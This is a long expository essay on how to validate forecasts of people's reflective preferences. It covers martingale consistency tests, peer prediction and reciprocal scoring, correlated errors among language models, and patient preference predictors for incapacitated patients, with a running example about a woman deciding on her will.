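Researchers can also test the property on people who really are reflecting, by recording a new forecast of their final verdict after each stage. In a ten-year programme, this could reveal a fault in the ten-year forecasts within months. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) provides a suitable test, which compares how far forecasts move with how much more certain they become.

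Let $p_t$ be the forecast after stage $t$. Its movement in the next stage is $(p_{t+1} - p_t)^2$. Expanding the square, and using the fact that the average of $p_{t+1}$ is $p_t$, gives

$$
E[(p_{t+1} - p_t)^2] = E[p_{t+1}^2] - 2p_t\,E[p_{t+1}] + p_t^2 = E[p_{t+1}^2] - p_t^2.
$$

Now measure uncertainty by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a forecast of 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. Its expected reduction over the same stage is

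$$
p_t(1-p_t) - E[p_{t+1}(1-p_{t+1})] = E[p_{t+1}^2] - p_t^2.
$$

The right-hand sides are the same, so expected movement equals expected reduction in uncertainty. Adding up the stages gives the same equality for the whole year. Here are some possible sequences of forecasts:

| Forecasts | Total movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, then 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chance | 0.09 | 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09 |
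| 0.5, 0.8, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09 |
| 0.7, then always 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.21 − 0.09 = 0.12 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

A predictor that regularly produces the second sequence overreacts, because its forecasts move three times as far as the gain in certainty justifies. One that regularly produces the third becomes confident too easily. The test concerns averages, so one strange sequence is only weak evidence of a fault. A good predictor's forecast may well fall from 0.8 back to 0.5 if Ana's solicitor finds an error in the accounts.

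Random variation can also make a sound predictor fail the movement test. Suppose a language model's forecast varies by about 0.05 each time it is asked the same question. If one month's forecast is too high by chance, both the move up to it and the move back down are too large. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to AI agents, allows for this shared noise. With a variance of $v = 0.05^2 = 0.0025$, the noise adds an expected $2v = 0.005$ to each month's movement, or 0.06 over twelve months. This is a substantial error, because a forecast that starts at 0.7 has only 0.21 of uncertainty to lose. Researchers can correct for it by asking the question twice each month. The average squared gap between the two answers is also $2v$, so they can subtract it from each month's movement.

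*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler test of whether a model's starting forecast predicts the direction of its next change. The score is the slope of a straight line fitted to the changes against the starting forecasts. For example, if forecasts that start at 0.7 rise by 0.04 on average and forecasts that start at 0.3 fall by 0.04, the slope is $0.08/0.4 = 0.2$. A positive slope means that models tend to become more extreme in the direction they already leaned.

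He and colleagues found this pattern in many models and several kinds of question, including value-laden posts from a forum where people invite others to change their minds. Where the answers were known, models with higher scores also tended to have worse Brier scores. A separate language model estimated the beliefs from what each model wrote, so the results depend partly on the accuracy of those estimates. The slope can also miss a constant drift. A predictor that raises every forecast by 0.05 has a slope of zero but is not a martingale, so researchers should also check the average change.

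### What a consistent predictor can get wrong

A predictor that gives everyone a 0.7 chance of yes and a 0.3 chance of anything else passes the negation check. Its forecasts never move and never become more certain, so it also passes the movement test. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 0.5 to every question passes three of their ten checks.

The constant forecast would fail the test if the final verdict were included. Suppose only half of the participants say yes at the end of their year, and researchers count each verdict, 1 or 0, as the last forecast in its sequence. The average movement is then $0.5 \times 0.3^2 + 0.5 \times 0.7^2 = 0.29$, while uncertainty falls by only 0.21. Including the verdicts makes this a test of calibration, but there is no verdict to include for Ana.

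More elaborate mistakes can be consistent too. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent, and whose forecasts contain no contradiction. A predictor trained mostly on charity volunteers might overestimate everyone's generosity by a similar amount on every question. Without contradicting itself, it could give Ana a 0.7 chance of leaving at least half her estate and a 0.85 chance of leaving at least a quarter, when the true chances are 0.45 and 0.6.

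Consistency also gives no reason to prefer either of the two models of reflection that agreed on all data up to one day but not about ten years. Each could produce consistent predictions for every question about Ana, and so could any mixture of them. A martingale of probabilities always converges to a limit, which *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) treats as a language model's final belief, but the two models can converge to different limits.

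Training a predictor on these checks also makes them less informative. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes how researchers reduced martingale violations by training a language model on its own consistency. That may make the model more useful, but a good result on the same check afterwards is weak evidence that its forecasts have become more accurate. Researchers should keep some checks out of training, just as they keep some participants out.

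### Paying people to agree

Another approach, *peer prediction*, scores each forecaster by how well it predicts other forecasters' answers instead of the outcome. The simplest version pays people when their answers match, but this discourages them from using anything they alone know. In an example from *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025), someone who recognizes an animal in a picture as an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because few others will know the exact species. Similarly, a forecaster who has read an obscure study of widows' wills may ignore it when forecasting Ana's verdict.

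The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, is meant to fix this. Each person says what she thinks and how she expects others to answer, and an answer scores higher if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 40 per cent of a panel think Ana would say yes, but the panel's typical prediction was 25 per cent. "Yes" then scores $\ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47$, and "no" scores $\ln(0.60/0.75) = -0.22$. People also earn points for predicting the distribution of answers well.

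Rewarding answers that are more common than the panel predicted can encourage honesty, because people's own opinions are evidence about other people's. Someone who thinks Ana would say yes has one more reason than the rest of the panel to believe that others think so too, so they should expect "yes" to be more common than the panel predicts. The argument assumes that the panel is large, that its members start from the same background beliefs, and that the others answer honestly. Even then, the reward encourages forecasters to report what they think, which may be wrong.

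Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can verify, and concluded that the evidence that they work is still too sparse and weak to recommend them. Many are so complicated that participants can't tell how their answers affect their pay, and incentives people don't understand are unlikely to change what they do.

### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that is easier to explain. The organizer recruits forecasters with good track records, divides them into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each forecaster according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. For Ana, each team would forecast the probability that she ticks yes at the end of the stated year.

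Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other may settle on an easy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Each shared answer is an *equilibrium*, meaning that nobody can gain by changing her answer alone. In Ana's case, the easy answer might be her starting verdict or 0.5.

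Karger and colleagues get rid of the lazy equilibria with further assumptions. Suppose at least one forecaster always does the careful work, the others know this, and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer. The others can then match her only by doing the work too. Their more formal model gives forecasters two goals, to be close to the truth and to be close to the others' average, with weights $\alpha$ and $w$. The best report is then

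$$
f = \frac{\alpha\,E[\text{truth}] + w\,E[\text{others' average}]}{\alpha + w}.
$$

Each forecaster has her own independent evidence, which is right on average. Because this evidence is her best guide to both the truth and what the others will report, she does best to report what it shows. A larger prize gives her more reason to gather better evidence.

Checking forecasts by agreement relies heavily on the assumption that the evidence is right on average. If everyone uses the same studies of charity volunteers, both teams may work carefully and still forecast 0.7 when the true chance is 0.45. Neither team would have a reason to change its forecast, and a larger prize would only bring them closer to 0.7.

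Private information is another difficulty, as with the Iberian lynx. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5 per cent, so a forecaster who finds the article has reason to use it. They also suggest keeping membership anonymous so that friends on opposite teams can't agree on answers.

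### Testing it on questions with answers

In their first study, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,284 people recruited online to three groups. All of them forecast ten quantities that would become known within weeks, such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and temperatures. One group competed for prizes for being close to the actual outcomes, and another for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The control group entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter.

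| Group | Median error, best estimates | Median error, full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

These are standardized errors, and lower is better. On best estimates, reciprocal scoring was clearly better than no incentive and not statistically significantly different from scoring on outcomes. When the researchers scored the full range of estimates, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, reciprocal scoring did somewhat worse than scoring on outcomes ($p = 0.03$).

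Participants in this study were trying to match 17 superforecasters, who were themselves competing to match the real outcomes. Lehmann notes that this differs from having two teams predict each other. The result shows that people will work to predict a panel they have reason to trust. It is weaker evidence about two panels that can only try to match each other. An organizer could offer only the latter for Ana's verdict, because nobody has an established record of forecasting what people would want after a year of reflection.

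### Thirteen policies against COVID-19

The second study used the method on questions that had no observable answer. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of COVID-19 with and without certain federal policies. They considered 11 single policies, such as a mask mandate, and two combinations. The forecasters were told to assume that each policy began immediately and everything else stayed the same. Without that instruction, they might have predicted more deaths with a mandate, because governments are more likely to impose one when an epidemic is severe. Ana's forecast needs a similar assumption, that she is given a year to think rather than choosing to take one.

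The teams largely agreed on which policies would save more lives in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between their estimates. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, mask distribution and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most, preventing over 40,000 deaths, and a $20 billion prize for a vaccine to save the fewest.

Nobody can check those estimates directly, because the policies didn't happen as described, but the forecasts without new policies can be compared with official death counts. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the official count was just under 379,000. The error of about 99,000 was more than double the largest policy effect the teams estimated. For 2021 the median forecast was about 110,000, and the count had reached nearly 317,000 by late September.

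These errors don't show that the ranking was wrong, since a forecaster can misjudge the size of an epidemic and still know which measures slow it. The 2020 count was also close to the forecasters' 75th percentile, so they hadn't ruled it out. But nobody could have learned from the teams' agreement how far off the baseline was. Later research found that banning only large gatherings had little effect, as the forecasters had predicted, but several studies found weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy.

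Most forecasters seem to have been honest. Of the 19 who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and put the average difference at about 15 per cent.

### Checking a few verdicts at random

Where researchers can observe even a few verdicts, they can do better than paying for agreement. Lehmann notes that proper scoring rules still reward honest forecasts when the chance of checking an answer is small. Suppose forecasters give probabilities for 100 people in Ana's position, and the organizer then picks two of those people by lot to receive the full year of reflection. Only the forecasts for those two earn money, but nobody knows beforehand who will be picked, so forecasters do best to be honest and careful about all 100. The organizer can multiply the prizes by 50 to keep the expected payment the same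 as if every forecast were scored.

Ana could have been in that lottery before she signed her will. Repeating the lottery would also build a record of accuracy on reflective verdicts, which peer prediction never does. The lottery can't help with Railton's fully informed adviser, or with a choice that somebody has already made and can't revisit.

### When the forecasters are language models

Human panels are expensive, so it is tempting to ask ten language models instead and treat their agreement as confirmation. How much their agreement is worth depends on how often they are wrong about the same people. Suppose two models are each right about 80 per cent of verdicts:

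| How often both are wrong | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|
| 4% (independent mistakes) | 94% |
| 12% | 86% |
| 20% (identical mistakes) | 80% |

In the last row, the second model adds nothing.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both missed an exam question, they often gave the same wrong answer, and that accurate models did so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on over 99 per cent of the questions that both missed. Choosing the most accurate models for a panel may therefore make its members less independent.

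In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Yet 98.4 per cent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

Models' confidence may not reveal when they agree on a wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes gave the same wrong answers to difficult science questions, both with high confidence. The sample was only 46 questions, and one of the main comparisons was not statistically significant.

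Models that have little else in common can choose the same wrong answer because it is plausible, so some agreement is expected. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by using other models to estimate how often two wrong answers would match anyway. It also counts cases where only one model is wrong. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, exactly one of two models is wrong on 15 and both are wrong on another 15, giving the same wrong answer on 12 of those. The models then share a wrong answer on 80 per cent of the questions that both miss, but on only 40 per cent of those that at least one misses.

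On a yes-or-no question, two wrong models always give the same wrong answer, so neither percentage applies directly to Ana's case. Researchers can test whether combining the models helps by using participants who did complete some reflection and comparing the Brier score of the ten models' average forecast with the scores of the individual models. If averaging hardly improves on the best individual model, agreement among the ten should add little confidence.

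There are reasons to expect models to share mistakes about reflection in particular. Developers train them on much of the same text, and few of the people who wrote it had spent a year considering the question they were writing about. In the simulation of the Korean deliberative poll, all six models finished on the opposite side from the majority of real participants, so their agreement would have misled anyone who had no other evidence.

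Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If two models give 0.3 and 0.8 for the same fully specified verdict, at least one forecast is 0.25 or more away from Ana's true chance of saying yes. The models may have been given different information about her, in which case giving both the same records should bring their forecasts closer together. If it doesn't, the difference probably comes from different assumptions about reflection, and a validator can look for a group of people whose verdicts would show which assumption is wrong.

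## A case in practice: predicting what incapacitated patients would want

Relatives, like models, can disagree about a counterfactual preference. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman who suffered a severe brain injury when her heart stopped. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on artificial nutrition. She had left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagreed about what she would have wanted.

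According to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, at least 70 per cent of deaths in American intensive care units follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and only about 5 per cent of patients can make that decision themselves. Clinicians have therefore had to act on predicted preferences for decades, and researchers have spent much of that time trying to measure how accurate the predictions are.

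### The substituted-judgment standard

The person who decides for a patient is called a surrogate (the term is unrelated to the surrogate index). In many Western countries, a surrogate should follow the patient's advance directive, a written statement of her wishes, if she left one. Otherwise the surrogate should apply *substituted judgment*, which means making the decision the patient would have made. If too little is known about her preferences to do that, the surrogate should choose what would be best for her.

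*Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits substituted judgment into the counterfactual question of what the patient would have decided in her current circumstances if she had been able to decide, and the normative claim that the surrogate ought to act on the answer. Validation concerns only the counterfactual question.

The question also doesn't specify whether S, if she could decide for an hour, would first hear from a neurologist how unlikely she was to recover. Presumably she would, since the standard refers to her actual circumstances. But a husband who remembers a remark she made while watching a hospital drama may be predicting what she would say without that information.

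### How often relatives are right

Nobody can ask S, so researchers test predictions on people who can still answer. They describe an imaginary illness to a competent person and ask which treatments she would want, then ask her surrogate to predict her answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) quotes a scenario in which a stroke has left the person in a coma and on a breathing machine for months. She is unlikely to wake, and the question is whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stops.

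*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), by the same three researchers, reviewed 16 studies of this kind, covering 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted 68 per cent of the answers correctly. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than the next of kin, and neither were those who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

The finding about discussion may be too pessimistic. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, includes a study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with markedly higher accuracy. In another study in the review, surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient talk about her values with a researcher.

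A figure of 68 per cent is also hard to interpret without a baseline. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* gives enough detail to work one out. It asked 200 pairs about treatment after a stroke, and the last column below comes from counting the patients' own answers:

| Choice offered to the patient | Surrogates right | Right if everyone gets the most common answer |
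|---|---|---|
| A clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| A procedure to remove the clot or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| A place in a randomized trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |

In all three scenarios, the surrogates would have been right more often if they had ignored what they knew about their relative and given the most common answer. The study reports this as a low *kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side says yes. The surrogates were right 76.5 per cent of the time overall, but kappa ranged only from −0.02 to 0.18.

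Some surrogates may be saying what they think is best for the patient rather than predicting what she would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 per cent of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on her preferences, and a review that found higher accuracy when researchers told relatives to use substituted judgment. A daughter who knows her mother would refuse treatment, but says "treat her" because she thinks treatment is best, will count as a poor predictor.

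### From group statistics to a model of one person

In their 2007 paper, Shalowitz and colleagues tested how accurately a simple rule predicts patients' treatment preferences. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance that she will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that she does not want it otherwise. They based the rule on surveys of the American public, so it uses no information about the individual patient.

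In the scenarios where the two could be compared, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and surrogates 78.4 per cent. Both figures overstate overall accuracy, since these scenarios were easier than the rest. Many also gave no numerical odds, so the researchers had the rule answer yes when the prognosis sounded hopeful and no when it didn't. Even so, surrogates did no better than a rule that gives every patient in a scenario the same answer, even though they had lived with the patients for years.

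In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a more detailed tool, the *patient preference predictor*. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, researchers would survey a large number of people about their characteristics, their attitudes and the treatments they would want in various scenarios. A statistical model would then use the answers of people similar to a patient to estimate what she would want. In an earlier example from Shalowitz and colleagues, if 90 per cent of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia if they had advanced Alzheimer's disease, then a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD would probably refuse them too.

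The personalized version that Earp and colleagues proposed in 2024 is a language model trained further on material by or about one patient. This could include her emails, medical records, answers to questionnaires and choices in experiments that make her trade one value against another. Developers could give the medical material more weight by training the model on it more often. The model would predict which treatment she would want, how strongly and with how much certainty, and how much she would want her family involved in the decision.

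Earp and colleagues expect two gains in accuracy. A statistical predictor will be wrong about anyone who differs from most people of the same age and background, whereas a model of S could learn her unusual views from what she wrote. If it also learned her general values, it might predict what she would want in illnesses that no survey covered. These are reasonable hopes, but using each person's earlier answers hardly improved the accuracy of Peng and colleagues' digital twins on new questions.

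### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Starke and colleagues built the first working predictor based on machine learning, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used data a hospital would probably have on file, and a third added information about the person's preferences. They split the participants into five groups and predicted each group's CPR preferences with a model trained on the other four.

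The best model had an average accuracy of 70.6 per cent, and all three models did better than the participants' partners. But the models also need to be compared with giving the same answer for everyone. In the stroke scenarios, if 65 per cent of participants wanted CPR, predicting yes for everyone would be right 65 per cent of the time, and the best model would improve on that by almost 6 points. The improvement would be less than 1 point if 70 per cent wanted it. Accuracy also doesn't show whether the predicted probabilities were calibrated, which a doctor who sees 0.9 for a patient would need to know.

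In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023, on 50 synthetic patients created from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in cost, expected survival, the chance of long-term survival and limits on health. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5 per cent accuracy, where guessing would score about 50. When they varied the number of example choices, accuracy rose from 53 per cent with five to 64 per cent with ten, then levelled off.

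In a later conference abstract, *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, the same group notes that the result of about 70 per cent came from patients with similar preferences, and that it is still unclear whether language models can predict choices that differ between individuals. If most patients prefer longer survival at a lower price, a model can score well by learning that, without learning how patients differ.

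Neither study tested a language model trained on a real person's own writing. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues say they are working on a detailed prototype but have not yet completed and formally tested one.

### From the answer key to the patient

All these tests compare predictions with what a competent person, real or synthetic, chose in an imagined situation. Treating a good score as evidence about S requires several further assumptions:

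| Assumption | Can researchers check it? |
|---|---|
| People would choose in a real emergency as they said they would in an imaginary one | Only for patients who can still decide when it comes |
| Becoming ill does not change what they want | Partly, by asking the same people again as their health declines |
| They would say the same if they understood the treatment | Yes, by informing them and asking again |
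| What they last said still holds once they cannot decide | No |

There is little direct evidence on whether findings about hypothetical choices hold for real ones. Earp and colleagues mention that people may give socially acceptable answers to hypothetical questions. Shalowitz and colleagues note that stress and grief may make surrogates less accurate in real cases than in studies, so the 68 per cent accuracy figure could be too high.

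Researchers could come closer to validating these predictions by studying patients who are about to lose capacity. They would predict each patient's choice from earlier records, then compare the prediction with what she says shortly before losing capacity and, if she recovers, afterwards. One hospital project already hopes to check its predictions with recovered patients. According to the press article *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?*, its researcher can verify a prediction only if the patient survives and later confirms it. This leaves out the cases in which doctors withheld treatment and the patient died. It also favours predictions that the patient would want treatment, because someone who has recovered well may be glad of the treatment even if she would have refused it in advance.

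There is more evidence on whether preferences stay the same as people become ill, but the two main reviews seem to disagree. *Stability of end-of-life preferences* (Auriemma, Nguyen and colleagues, 2014) found that more than 70 per cent of preferences were stable in 17 of 24 studies. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 more recent studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of those studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences.

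Part of the disagreement comes from how the reviews count unstable preferences. Murali and colleagues call a patient's preferences unstable if they changed at least once during a study, and some studies asked up to seven times. If people with settled views slip 8 per cent of the time, as in the noise-ceiling example, about 15 per cent will seem unstable after two answers and 44 per cent after seven. That is a rise of roughly 6 points per extra question. Among the better studies, Murali and colleagues found a rise of 7 points, plus or minus 5, so random slips could explain much of that pattern.

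They probably don't explain all of the changes. Individual studies in the review linked changes to depression, hopelessness, a recent hospital stay and a poor understanding of the prognosis. None of the studies that looked for a link with age or gender found one, which counts against relying on such facts to predict whose preferences will change. Auriemma and colleagues, however, found no consistent relationship between changes in health and changes in preferences. They also found that seriously ill people had more stable preferences than older adults without serious illness, so a predictor trained on a general survey may be learning from the less stable group.

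Stability also depends on the preference. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. At least 80 per cent gave stable ratings of the importance of being comfortable, remaining independent and three other aims, but only 61 per cent did so for extending life, the aim that matters most to a decision about resuscitation. The share who considered extending life important was 43 per cent at the start and 39 per cent at the end, so most of the individual changes do not show in the totals.

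The step from a stated wish to a considered one is easier to test. *Most ED Patients Overestimate Success of CPR* reports that many emergency patients have never had an informed conversation about survival rates. Only 10 to 20 per cent of people survive to leave hospital after CPR, and about half of the survivors have significant brain damage. Suppose 60 of 100 people say they want CPR, and 15 of those change their minds when they hear these figures. A model that predicted everyone's first answer perfectly would be right about 85 of their informed answers. Another model could predict the first answers less accurately but the informed answers more accurately.

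Small discrepancies add up. If a yes-or-no prediction matches one answer with probability $a$, and that answer matches the next with probability $b$ independently, the prediction matches the next with probability

$$
ab + (1-a)(1-b).
$$

Suppose a model predicts people's answers to hypothetical questions with 70 per cent accuracy. Suppose also that 85 per cent of those answers would stay the same in a real emergency, 85 per cent of the resulting answers would stay the same after the onset of illness, and 85 per cent of those would stay the same with full information. If the errors are independent, accuracy falls to 64, 60 and then 57 per cent. But they may not be independent, and accuracy could even rise if the model's mistakes were mostly about people who later changed their minds to match its prediction. Without data that follow the same people through every step, nobody can tell whether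 accuracy rises or falls.

Even such data could not confirm a prediction about the incapacitated patient herself. Earp and colleagues (2026) explain that a patient who dies can never confirm a decision, while one who recovers may give a different answer from the one she would have given before. The illness may have been a transformative experience in Paul's sense, and it may be unclear whether she is the same person in the relevant respects. They conclude that the problem comes from incapacity itself, so it affects relatives' predictions as much as an algorithm's, and that the sensible response is to compare methods using the best approximations available. This is reasonable, but the method that best predicts hypothetical answers might not be the best at predicting informed ones.

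### The dispute over accuracy

Some critics argue that even an accurate predictor could be the wrong way to decide. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) describes the worry that decisions would rest on correlations with race, age or socioeconomic status instead of the patient's own values. The man with the PhD might refuse antibiotics because he dreads outliving his memory. If his doctors withhold them because men of his ethnicity and education usually refuse, they make the choice he would have made, but for a reason he might find insulting.

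A personalized predictor would meet part of this objection by drawing on what the patient wrote. But Starke and another critic, Jox, point out that a language model may default to the views most common in its original training data. It would then still be relying on group statistics, and less openly than a survey does. Earp and colleagues treat this as a technical problem. A validator could test for it by measuring accuracy separately for people who gave an uncommon answer, as long as the test also counts how often the model wrongly predicts that answer for everyone else.

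Starke and Jox, who have since helped to build the Swiss predictor, also hold that respecting a patient requires understanding the reasoning behind her preference, which they doubt a language model can do. Earp and colleagues reply with the case of a relative who correctly reports what the patient said she wanted but doesn't know why. Few people would say this relative fails to respect her, and many patients can't explain their own preferences. This reply seems right about reports but less convincing about guesses. The relative repeats what the patient said, whereas the predictor only infers what she would want, and knowing her reasons would help to show whether that inference extends to a situation she never discussed.

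Earp and colleagues add that a model could at least cite evidence for people to evaluate, such as an email in which the patient said she would never want to live if she couldn't communicate. The email would be useful, but citing it would not prove that the model had based its prediction on it.

The philosopher Jakob Mainz argues that many patients also have strong preferences about how others infer their wishes, and some might object to an algorithm reading their social media posts. Earp and colleagues reply that patients could decide in advance whether to allow a predictor and what data it may use. That wouldn't help patients who didn't plan ahead, for whom a predictor is most useful.

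Many surrogates don't see accuracy as the only aim either. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor. The other five said they would not use one because they decide by the patient's best interests. A major theme of the interviews was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) suggest using predictors in best-interest decisions too. A prediction would then be one piece of evidence about what would be good for the patient, and nobody would have to present it as the patient's own choice.

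These objections show that a validator can test the wrong quantity even when the prediction is accurate. If S would have wanted her husband to make the decision he thought best, a correct forecast of her own view on tube feeding does not settle what she would have wanted done.

### What carries over to Ana

Ana's husband and children could forecast her reflective verdict, as surrogates do for patients. Her predictor should also have to be more accurate than they are, though the stroke study suggests that this may not be hard. Ana could forecast her own verdict too, which would be a useful baseline even if people are often poor judges of their future preferences, as some of Earp and colleagues' critics say of patients.

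The medical accuracy figures do not apply to Ana's predictor. They measure how well someone can guess a stated wish, which corresponds to Ana's starting verdict. Anyone can learn that verdict by asking her, so guessing it correctly 70 per cent of the time would be worthless. Her predictor has to estimate how the verdict would change over a year, and none of the medical tests scored that kind of prediction.

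In other respects, Ana's case is easier. She can correct false information about herself, reject a source she finds intrusive and explain what she was thinking when she wrote an old email. She can also read the tax briefing this afternoon and answer again, which would replace part of the prediction with an observation. S could do none of this, so her relatives had to rely on whatever she had said before she became ill.

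## Acting on a prediction whose last step cannot be tested

Ana has read the tax briefing and answered again, but she still has to sign her will without knowing what she would want after a year of reflection. Suppose her predictor has done well on every test researchers could run, the longest of which lasted a month. The researchers now have to report its one-year forecast, and Ana has to decide how far to act on it.

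### Reporting the forecast

A single figure of 0.7 would hide how well the evidence supports each part of the forecast. A more useful report might look like this, with invented figures:

| Ana's answer | Chance of yes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| After a month | 0.70 | Scored: of 200 held-out participants with forecasts near 0.7, 141 said yes |
| After a year | 0.35 to 0.80 | Extrapolated: assumes that answers change at most twice as much over the next eleven months as they did between the first weekend and the end of the first month |
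| With full information | 0.75, or 0.45 with a different prior | Prior alone: no observed reflection bears on it |

The second row builds on the first. In the study, a quarter of the people who said yes after a weekend said no after a month, and a sixth of those who said no switched to yes. Doubling those rates allows up to half of the yes answers and up to a third of the no answers to change by the end of the year. If only yes answers change, Ana's chance of a yes falls to $0.70 \times 0.5 = 0.35$. If only no answers change, it rises to $0.70 + 0.30/3 = 0.80$.

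The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recommends starting with what the data establish under weak assumptions, then showing what each stronger assumption adds. With no assumption about the last eleven months, Ana's chance could be anything from 0 to 1. Allowing twice the earlier rate of change gives 0.35 to 0.80, and assuming nobody changes after the first month gives exactly 0.70. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. He calls filling a gap in the data with untenable assumptions "wishful extrapolation". Researchers who disagree about the figure of 0.70 may still agree on the wider range.

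Some statisticians find such ranges too wide to be useful. Manski recounts that in 1954 William Cochran helped propose a similarly cautious treatment of missing survey answers, but later decided that the resulting error figures were too large to help anyone. Whether Ana's range is too wide depends on how she wants to use it.

### Varying the untested assumption

The limit of twice the earlier rate is a judgment, so the report should also show what happens under other limits. This is a *sensitivity analysis*. If answers can change at up to $k$ times the earlier rate, for $k$ up to 4, Ana's chance lies between

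$$
0.70\left(1 - \frac{k}{4}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad 0.70 + 0.30 \times \frac{k}{6}.
$$

| Limit $k$ | Lowest chance | Highest chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.85 |

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed a well-known analysis of this kind for studies in which people choose their own treatment. *Confounding Heterogeneity in Multivariate Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies* (Frazier, Heng and Zhou, 2026) describes how it works for matched pairs. Suppose researchers match each person who chose to spend a year reflecting with a similar person who did not. Generosity, which nobody measured, might make someone more likely both to reflect and to say yes. Rosenbaum's parameter $\Gamma$ limits how much a hidden trait like this can affect the odds that one member of a pair, rather than the other, chose to reflect.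 When $\Gamma = 1$, both members were equally likely to be the one who reflected, and when $\Gamma = 2$, one could have been up to twice as likely as the other.

Suppose that in 100 pairs exactly one member says yes, and that in 70 of these it is the reflector. If reflection has no effect and $\Gamma = 1$, a result at least this extreme is as likely as getting at least 70 heads in 100 fair coin flips, which has a probability of about 0.00004. For a larger $\Gamma$, the worst case is a coin that lands heads with probability $\Gamma/(1+\Gamma)$. The probability of at least 70 heads rises to 0.025 at $\Gamma = 1.5$ and to about 0.28 at $\Gamma = 2$. The evidence for an effect remains statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level until $\Gamma$ reaches about 1.6.

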